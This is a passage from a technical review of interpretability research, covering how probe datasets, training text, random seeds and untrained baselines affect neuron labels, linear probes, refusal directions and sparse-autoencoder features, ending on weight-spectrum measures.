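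Another method, Network Dissection (NetDissect), starts from a list of concepts and a set of images in which people have marked where each concept appears. It scores each pairing of a neuron and a concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the neuron is highly active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. Each neuron gets its highest-scoring concept as its label.

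Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe most labelling methods as one search:

ĉ = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c; D).

Here f is the neuron's activation, C is the list of candidate concepts, sim is a similarity score such as IoU, and D is the probe dataset. Changing D can change which concept scores highest even if the neuron responds to every image as before.

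Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of images with a dog and 5% of images without one. If we count whole images instead of areas, the neuron's IoU with "dog" is 0.08 when dogs appear in 0.5% of images, as in ADE20K, and 0.66 when they appear in 12%, as in Pascal. Another label with an IoU of 0.2 on both datasets would score higher than "dog" on ADE20K but lower on Pascal.

Scores for rare concepts are also less certain. One common score is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. Yan and colleagues give a 95% margin of error for it of

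√(log 40 / (2ρ(1 − ρ)|D|)),

where ρ is the concept's frequency and |D| is the number of images. For dogs, the margin is 0.04 on Pascal's 10,103 images and 0.14 on ADE20K's 19,733, so the larger dataset gives the less certain score.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, it needed the fewest samples to stabilize, but the resulting value can be uninformative. In one simulation, the concept occurred in 0.1% of inputs and the neuron was active on 5% of inputs, including 90% of those with the concept. The accuracy was 95.08%, but a concept that never occurred would have scored 95%.

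### One scene classifier, two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much these labels change in practice. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene and used NetDissect to label 123 neurons in its last hidden layer, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. According to the main text of their paper, 60 of the neurons received very different labels. The appendix puts the number at 69. Here are some of the labels, with their IoU scores:

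| Neuron | ADE20K label | Pascal label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.08) | Potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | Runway (0.07) | Airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.07) | Horse (0.17) |
| 257 | Tent (0.04) | Bus (0.28) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.19) | Television (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the two labels for each of neurons 9 and 435 as similar and the other three pairs as different. A reader who considered "runway" and "airplane" different labels would count more changes.

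Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which could explain why different datasets lead to different labels. To check this, the researchers looked for neurons whose two labels both had an IoU above 0.04, NetDissect's usual threshold. Only 7 of the 69 qualified, so they rejected the explanation. I don't think this check rules it out, because a concept's IoU is low in datasets where the concept is rare. A neuron that responded reliably to both horses and pool tables could fail the check if one of the datasets contained few pool tables.

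Some labels would probably also change between two random halves of ADE20K. The count of 60 includes any such changes, so it may overstate the effect of switching datasets.

The researchers also explained the network's predictions for whole scenes by fitting a formula that predicts its output from the objects in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. The explanation for "cornfield" included field and plant with ADE20K, but tyre and dog with Pascal. Photographs of the same type of scene can look very different in the two datasets. ADE20K's bedroom photographs mostly show the full room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed.

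The network may not use a concept, even a sensible one. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept in a larger collection that includes both datasets, and found most concepts harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Toilet" and "shower" were harder to learn than "bathroom", which makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the scene classifier had far more training images.

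### One BERT neuron in three text collections

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a third pattern for the BERT neuron that had seemed to represent song titles in Quora questions and events with dates in Wikipedia. In a collection of novels, the sentences that activated it most strongly were about people taking something out of a pocket or case.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four text collections. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, which is a random weighted sum of the layer's 768 neurons. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

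| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is little evidence that the neuron has a special role. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction often have something in common. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, so what those sentences have in common differs between collections.

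The top ten also overrepresent unusual sentences. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. Outliers don't fully explain the variation between collections, because the patterns still varied after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences. The annotators' habits also affected the results, with one annotator finding about 0.6 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

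But some relationships held in every collection. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any one collection, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and about one in 13 million in all four. The relationships found in all four are much better candidates for properties of the network itself, although they mostly involve very common words such as "can" and "is", and a list of ten sentences would be unlikely to reveal them.

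### Resampling a dataset is not the same as changing it

Yan and colleagues developed a way to measure how stable a neuron's label is. They draw 100 new datasets from the original, each the same size, allowing images to repeat. They label the neuron on each new dataset and collect the labels, most frequent first, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On an image network trained on ImageNet, NetDissect's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to score the concepts.

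This resampling would be a good baseline for the Ramaswamy comparison because it shows how much labels change through random sampling alone. However, it can't reveal what the original dataset lacks, such as negative inputs to the |x| network. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that their final set contains the right label, but the proof assumes that the right concept is on the candidate list and beats the others by a fixed margin.

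*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into more specific subunits instead of looking for one label for each neuron. In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, one neuron responded to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The subunits responded to narrower patterns, such as sports scores and cell biology. Before the split, the second neuron's description had scored 0.93 in an automated test, so a good score doesn't mean that a neuron responds to only one kind of text.

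### Does each neuron have one main job?

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that neurons are easier to understand than such examples suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

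A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another AI model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages. The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is better evidence because the new text was outside the corpus. But text written to fit a description can only confirm that the neuron responds to what is described, and can't reveal what else it responds to.

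A neuron's main role depends on the probe dataset. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. If mentions of Colorado activate it in one of every 1,000 ordinary passages, and mentions of tornadoes in one of every 50,000, Colorado accounts for 98% of the passages that activate it. If the dataset is instead a collection of storm reports where tornadoes activate it in one of every 20 passages, and Colorado still in one of every 1,000, Colorado accounts for only 2%.

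The Goodfire results cover several models, including some with trillions of parameters, but do not break down the main percentages by kind of text. In a response on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what the dataset contained and suggested testing the claims on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Until someone compares the 90% figure across such collections, it is best read as an estimate for the text Goodfire used.

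Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their loss was allowed to rise by the same amount. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number grew about twentyfold, so sparse activity can still leave many neurons to understand.

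Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron promotes the same word, "John", in two largely unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

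This is compatible with the BERT result, which concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. It also points to a part of the neuron's effect that does not depend on data. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state, and the weights alone determine that list. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the list with the J-lens, which Elie's *J-space, open models* describes as an average effect over many positions and prompts, so their interpretation does depend on a probe dataset. The 1% figure also depends on which cases the researchers sampled.

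### Two accurate directions at right angles

A concept may correspond to a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single neuron. One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations on inputs without the concept from the average on inputs with it. Another is to train a linear probe to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for 32 concepts, again separately on ADE20K and Pascal. The concepts were reasonably easy to detect, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Two random directions in this 512-unit layer would typically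 have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

For example, suppose a concept raises the average activation of each of two units by 2. In dataset A, the first unit's activations otherwise have a variance of 1, and the second's have a variance of 25 because other things in the images affect it. In dataset B, the variances are swapped. A linear probe relies mainly on the less noisy unit, so its weights are proportional to (1, 0.04) on A and (0.04, 1) on B.

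| Method | Cosine between A and B directions | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Difference of averages | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both units carry the concept, and the network is the same throughout. The linear probes differ because each also adapts to the noise in its own dataset. The difference of averages does not account for the noise, so it is identical on both datasets but less accurate than the linear probe on each.

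Small samples can also lower the cosine. Suppose a concept shifts the activations of a 512-unit layer by a distance of 2, and each unit has noise with a variance of 1. If we estimate the direction as the difference between the average of 100 images with the concept and the average of a very large number without it, two independent estimates from the same distribution will have a cosine of only about 0.44. Many of the 32 concepts may have had few examples, since they only had to appear in at least 1% of images. Comparing two halves of one dataset would help separate this effect from the effect of changing datasets.

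The AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88 come from testing each direction on the dataset used to find it, so we can't tell from them whether the ADE20K direction for "rock" would also detect rocks in Pascal. In the two-unit example, the linear probe's AUC would fall to 0.62, but two directions at right angles can work equally well on both datasets if the units are equally noisy.

### Should the probe data resemble the training data?

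Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. In a supporting experiment, they replaced the scene classifier's last layer with a new one trained to copy the original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of images when trained and tested on ADE20K, and on 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same source as its training images, agreement was 89.3%.

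A perfect copy was possible in every case, since the original last layer used the same activations. The shortfall must therefore come from fitting the layer to limited data. Pascal has about half as many images as ADE20K, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the difference between them.

The advice makes sense for someone who wants to know what the network learned to do. In the two-unit example, training data would show which unit was more reliable during training. But if the network will be used on photographs like those in Pascal, a direction fitted to its training data may fail on them. Training-like data can also miss behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. In these cases it is better to use several probe datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and to include one that resembles the intended use.

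The advice is also hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude more generally that an explanation applies only to images from the probe dataset's distribution. That conclusion seems too strong for the 63 neurons whose labels stayed the same or similar.

### When a linear probe fails on new data

A linear probe assigns an input to a class if w·x + b is positive, where x is the list of activations and the researcher fits the weights w and the bias b to labelled examples. Researchers usually test the probe on held-out examples from the same dataset, which measures how well it works on more data of that kind. A transfer test uses a different dataset.

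A linear probe's threshold can be wrong for a new dataset even if its direction still separates the classes. Suppose a probe for lies gives lies a score of 1 and honest statements a score of −1. If every score is 3 higher on a new dataset, the probe will call everything a lie and be right only half the time on balanced data. But lies still score higher than honest statements, so the AUC is still 1. Adjusting b would fix the problem.

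If the direction itself fails on the new dataset, there are at least three possible reasons. The linear probe may have learned a spurious cue, such as the word "not", that was common in the lies it was trained on. The new dataset may use the same label for a different concept, for example by counting misleading but true statements as lies. Or the network may represent lies along several directions, only one of which was useful on the training dataset.

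Here is a hypothetical example of each, with equal numbers of lies and honest statements:

| Cause | Accuracy on first dataset | Accuracy on second dataset | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" appears in 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements in the first dataset, but equally often in both in the second | 90% | 50% | Balance the word in the first dataset, and accuracy there falls to 50% |
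| 40% of the "lies" in the second dataset are true but misleading | 100% | 80% | Relabel those statements as honest, and accuracy rises to 100% |
| The network uses one direction for lies about itself and another for lies about the world | 100% | 50% | Train on both datasets, and accuracy is high on both |

Training a probe on both datasets can also stop it from relying on a spurious cue, so good accuracy after combined training doesn't prove that there are several directions. One would first have to check that the original linear probe still works on the first dataset when the likely cues are balanced.

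The Ramaswamy results may have more than one of these causes. "Dog" in the explanation for cornfields looks like a spurious cue, while "plant" and "potted plant" are slightly different concepts. We can't identify the cause from the angle between two directions.

Researchers can use single neurons as detectors instead of fitting a classifier to labelled data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this on harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons reduces the risk of learning a cue from a labelled dataset, but the choice of text still matters because the researchers chose the neurons partly by looking at the passages that activated them most.

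### Eleven directions for refusal

Refusal in language models is a real case of several directions sharing one label. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model should refuse or that it refuses by mistake. Some ask for harmful content, while others lack necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. For each set, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts in the set. Most sets used the same pool of harmless prompts, so differences between the directions came mainly from the refused prompts.

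In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for missing information or missing abilities. With only 32 prompts on each side, sampling noise probably lowered the cosines somewhat, but it wouldn't explain this grouping.

Adding any of the 11 directions to the model's activations had almost the same effect on how often it refused. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. But its refusals differed in style, from citing a policy to asking for missing details, so the directions may not all represent the same thing.

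When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts in sets about missing information or abilities. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly. The model seems to have several components that contribute to refusal, and a direction found with harmful requests alone captures only some of them.

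## Sparse autoencoder features and the text they are trained on

Joad and colleagues had to collect prompts that a model refuses before they could compute a refusal direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled prompts, but someone still has to choose the ordinary text to run through the model. The SAE learns thousands of directions at once from the model's activations on that text, and researchers then inspect the directions to see what each one might represent.

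### Which patterns get an entry

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero. The decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(Eh + e), ĥ = Dz + d.

The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Each position in z is one entry of the dictionary, usually called a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the training loss as

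‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and α sets how strongly the loss penalizes using many features at once. TopK SAEs limit the number of active features directly, by keeping only the k largest values in z for each token.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all tokens in the text, so common patterns count for more. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more entry. Pattern A occurs once in 1,000 tokens and adds 4 to the squared error whenever no entry covers it. Pattern B occurs once in 100,000 tokens and adds 40. An entry for A lowers the average error by 0.004 and an entry for B by only 0.0004, so A gets the entry. If B occurs once in 1,000 tokens in some other text, an entry for B lowers the average error there by 0.04, so B gets the entry even though the language model is the same.

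Correlations between patterns can also change the directions an SAE learns for them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, varying the correlations between features while keeping their true directions fixed. If one feature tended to appear alongside four others, the SAE mixed some of that feature's direction into the directions it learned for those four. If the feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount, and if there was no correlation, it mixed in none.

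### Refusal in web text and in chat text

In 2024, researchers tested how much the training text affects whether an SAE finds something people would want it to find. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model, using the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other. Both SAEs had 32,768 entries and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers put the Pile passages into the model's chat format so that formatting alone would not explain differences between the two.

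| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |

Each SAE did worse on the other's training text, using more features but explaining about six percentage points less variance than the SAE trained on that text. This loss was modest, but the gap between the SAEs was far larger for refusal.

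The researchers computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by taking the difference between the average activations for each type, as Joad and colleagues did. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and computed the direction again from the reconstructions. The direction from the chat SAE's reconstructions had a markedly higher cosine similarity to the original.

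They also measured how many features it takes to approximate the refusal direction. For each SAE, they ranked the features by how differently each responded to harmful and harmless instructions, then fitted a weighted sum of the top k to the direction. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to fit the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to have their own dictionary entry, while text that merely mentions harm is common enough to have one. To see how frequency could affect an entry, suppose one has to cover both kinds of text, and their activations have the same length but point 60 degrees apart. The best single direction has a cosine of 0.50 with the direction for harmful instructions if 99% of the examples are mentions of harm, and above 0.99 if 90% are harmful instructions.

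The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile. The choice of text mattered more than the model version for reconstructing this direction.

This is strong evidence that an SAE can miss a direction the model has, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the model was small, there was only one SAE per dataset, and a wider dictionary might have included a refusal feature. The result also doesn't count against the view that structure belongs to the weights, since the model had the refusal direction whether or not the Pile SAE had a feature for it.

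### Moving a dictionary from a base model to a chat model

Reusing an SAE also means running it on new data. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 entries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text. They then measured the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained on general text with the base model, on chat text with the base model, and on chat text with the chat model.

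Switching to chat text again had the larger effect, raising the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Qwen2.5 was an exception, and its unexplained variance rose very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in the base model's training data, which would make chat text less of a change.

They conclude that training a chatbot mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. Refusal is a hard case for this account. On Gemma-2-2B, they tried to build the chat model's refusal direction from the base model's dictionary. They chose the features that responded most to harmful instructions, once by running the chat model and once by running the base model.

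| Features used | Cosine, chosen with the chat model | Cosine, chosen with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both lists, which fits the idea that existing features have taken on new uses. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. The missing part could be something new in the chat model, or something the dictionary never learned because its training text contained so few harmful requests. The earlier Qwen result makes the second explanation quite plausible.

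### The same text and a different seed

We need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same text would differ before we can attribute a difference between SAEs to the text. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* changed only the seed and kept the text and its order the same.

The entries of two dictionaries come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with exactly one feature in the other and maximizes the total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier was for an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, and the overlap was 42% for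 one with about 33,000 entries on Pythia-160M.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Agreement between SAEs fell with dictionary size, rose with longer training, and was higher with the older kind of penalty than with TopK. A different seed might therefore have somewhat changed the matches that Gordon and colleagues found between susceptibility clusters and SAE features.

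Gerasimov and colleagues found much better agreement when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. However, they used smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 entries, and compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test.

The unstable features were less important to the model. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

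However, the unstable features weren't just noise. Although the individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Three dimensions are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The directions within each dictionary are perpendicular to one another and span the whole space. No direction in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two have no matching directions. A researcher who compared only the spaces they span would find them identical.

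### How much of the difference comes from the text

The most direct comparison of seeds and datasets is *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, which trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small. It counted a feature as matched if its decoder direction was close enough to any direction in the other dictionary. These are the results for dictionaries with 12,288 entries:

| What differed | Features matched |
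|---|---|
| Seed only, both on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, both on TinyStories | 56% |
| Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories consists of simple stories written by a language model, and the other collections are mostly web text. If the text made no difference, we would expect at least 55% of the features to match in every row. The share that matched was a little over half of that for two broad collections of web text, and about a ninth of that for TinyStories and RedPajama. Changing the text removed between roughly half and nine-tenths of the agreement that remains after a change of seed. Peng and colleagues generally found more overlap than this between SAEs trained on different text, so the range in the table may not hold for other models.

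I think this establishes that the text has its own effect, at least on GPT-2 small. The size is less certain. One cannot subtract the 55% from every comparison as a fixed amount of noise, because agreement between seeds also depends on the text. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, on several kinds of text. For Pythia-2.8B, each pair shared 29% of its features when the text was the model's own output, 22% on two collections of instructions, and 13% on a third, FLAN.

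Cho and colleagues argue that SAEs are less stable when trained on text unlike the model's training data. Their comparison with instruction data supports this, but their comparison with web text supports it less well. In all five models for which they trained SAEs on both the Pile and the model's own output, the SAEs agreed slightly more on the Pile. They suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned, while the generated text was narrower. Whatever the explanation, a fair comparison of two datasets needs a seed baseline for each.

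The amount of text also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but on Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the features closely matched it. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with mostly different features, so a good reconstruction score is not evidence that retraining would produce the same features.

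Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data must converge to the same features as the data grow, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs have the same objective and draw on the same population of activations.
- The average loss on the sample approaches the average over that population.
- Training gets close to the best dictionary for its sample.
- Only one dictionary is best for the population, apart from the order of its entries.

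An SAE trained on web text and one trained on chat text fail the first condition because their activations come from different populations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect them to agree, however much text they are trained on. The results on seeds suggest that the third or fourth condition often fails too. If so, training on more data from a single source might not make SAEs agree either.

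Even the choice of activations within one source changes the scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as spread out as possible. Random samples gave better reconstructions, while spread-out ones gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If an SAE's features depend this much on the text, some of them might have little to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

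- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred

Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of RedPajama. To score the features, they sampled 100 per SAE and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each one from passages that activated it. They then gave Llama passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the description alone, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Guessing would score 0.5.

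In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Across the range of models, reconstruction for the random versions was also usually much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, however, features from random networks had noticeably lower scores. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the results.

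The control kept all of the trained weights after the embeddings and still scored near chance, while networks with no trained weights scored well. In all the versions that scored well, a given token always entered the network as the same vector. This was enough for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature activated on the word "papers" in all of its top passages.

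A random network can preserve this kind of pattern because of how its layers work. Suppose the inputs are sums of a few directions, x = As, where most of the numbers in s are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WA)s.

The directions change from A to WA, but s stays the same, so the outputs are still sums of a few directions. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such functions could even make word vectors easier to describe with a few active features. They leave open how much of their main result comes from patterns already in the text and how much comes from the architecture.

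A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a feature came from training. An SAE would find some of the same features in any network with the same architecture that processed the same text. Chughtai and Bushnaq raised a similar worry about reading a model's features from its activations. However, a random network also has its own structure and performs a simple computation, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might be describing that computation correctly.

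### Telling a trained network from a random one

Two sets of features can have the same average score and represent very different things, so similar scores don't mean that trained networks have no more structure than random ones. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs miss what training adds.

The trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens, measured as entropy. Entropy is 0 bits if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and 4 bits if it is spread evenly over 16. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

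The difference between random and trained networks was clearest in the relationship between entropy and interpretability. In random networks, features that were active on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The trained Pythia-6.9B also had features that were active on many tokens but still easy to describe. One would hope to find such features in a model that has learned what words mean, but an average over 100 features does not show them.

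Heap and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also distinguished trained networks from random ones. In one, interpretability scores separated trained and random transformers with a single layer, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. In the other, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a concept by itself, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to one symbol.

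Cho and colleagues responded to the random-network result by trying to filter out features that reflect the text rather than the model. They counted a feature as "fake" if it was active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own output had fewer fake features than SAEs trained on web text. This test may help remove features that respond to almost anything, but it wouldn't catch the feature for "papers", which is specific to one word and appeared in a network that had learned nothing.

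A more direct test would be to train SAEs on both web text and TinyStories, for a trained network and for a copy with random weights. If the dictionaries differed between datasets just as much for the random copy, differences in word frequency could explain the disagreement. If they differed more for the trained network, the text would also affect which of its learned features an SAE finds.

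## Can a network be measured without data?

An SAE's dictionary depends on its training text, so an obvious remedy is to measure something that needs no text. Several methods start from the weights, and others try to work from artificial inputs or just a few prompts.

### Weight norms and spectra

The simplest weights-only measurement is a norm, such as the sum of the squared weights. A spectrum gives more detail. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each eigenvalue is the squared factor by which W stretches its input along one direction.

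Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that the larger eigenvalues of trained layers tend to follow a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Multiplying λ by 10 divides the density by 100 if α is 2, and by 10,000 if α is 4. A small α therefore means very large eigenvalues are relatively common, which Martin and Mahoney take as a sign that the layer has learned strong correlations. In well-trained networks, α usually lies between about 2 and 6.

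Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested this on hundreds of public vision and language models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021). Among well-trained models, norms correlated well with reported test accuracy, but they often failed to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Measures based on the exponent α did better at both. For example, OpenAI's GPT is a worse model than its successor GPT-2, as its larger exponents correctly suggest, even though its smaller norms would normally suggest that it is better.

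Later tests were more mixed. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney examined networks from a competition on predicting how well networks generalise. Measures of the eigenvalues' size worked well across the whole collection but could fail among networks of the same depth, while α showed the opposite pattern. In 2023, Yang and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, compared 28 measures on language models, including 51 pretrained transformers. Measures based on power laws and similar distributions correlated with quality better than more popular measures did.

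All of these studies evaluated the measures by accuracy on some dataset. A model can be accurate on news and poor on program code, but it has only one set of exponents, so α can't predict the difference.

A measure computed only from the weights can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. For example, in a network that computes a·ReLU(bx), changing (a, b) from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10) raises the squared weight norm from 2 to 100.01 but leaves every output unchanged, because 0.1 × ReLU(10x) equals ReLU(x). The exact LLC is the same at both settings.

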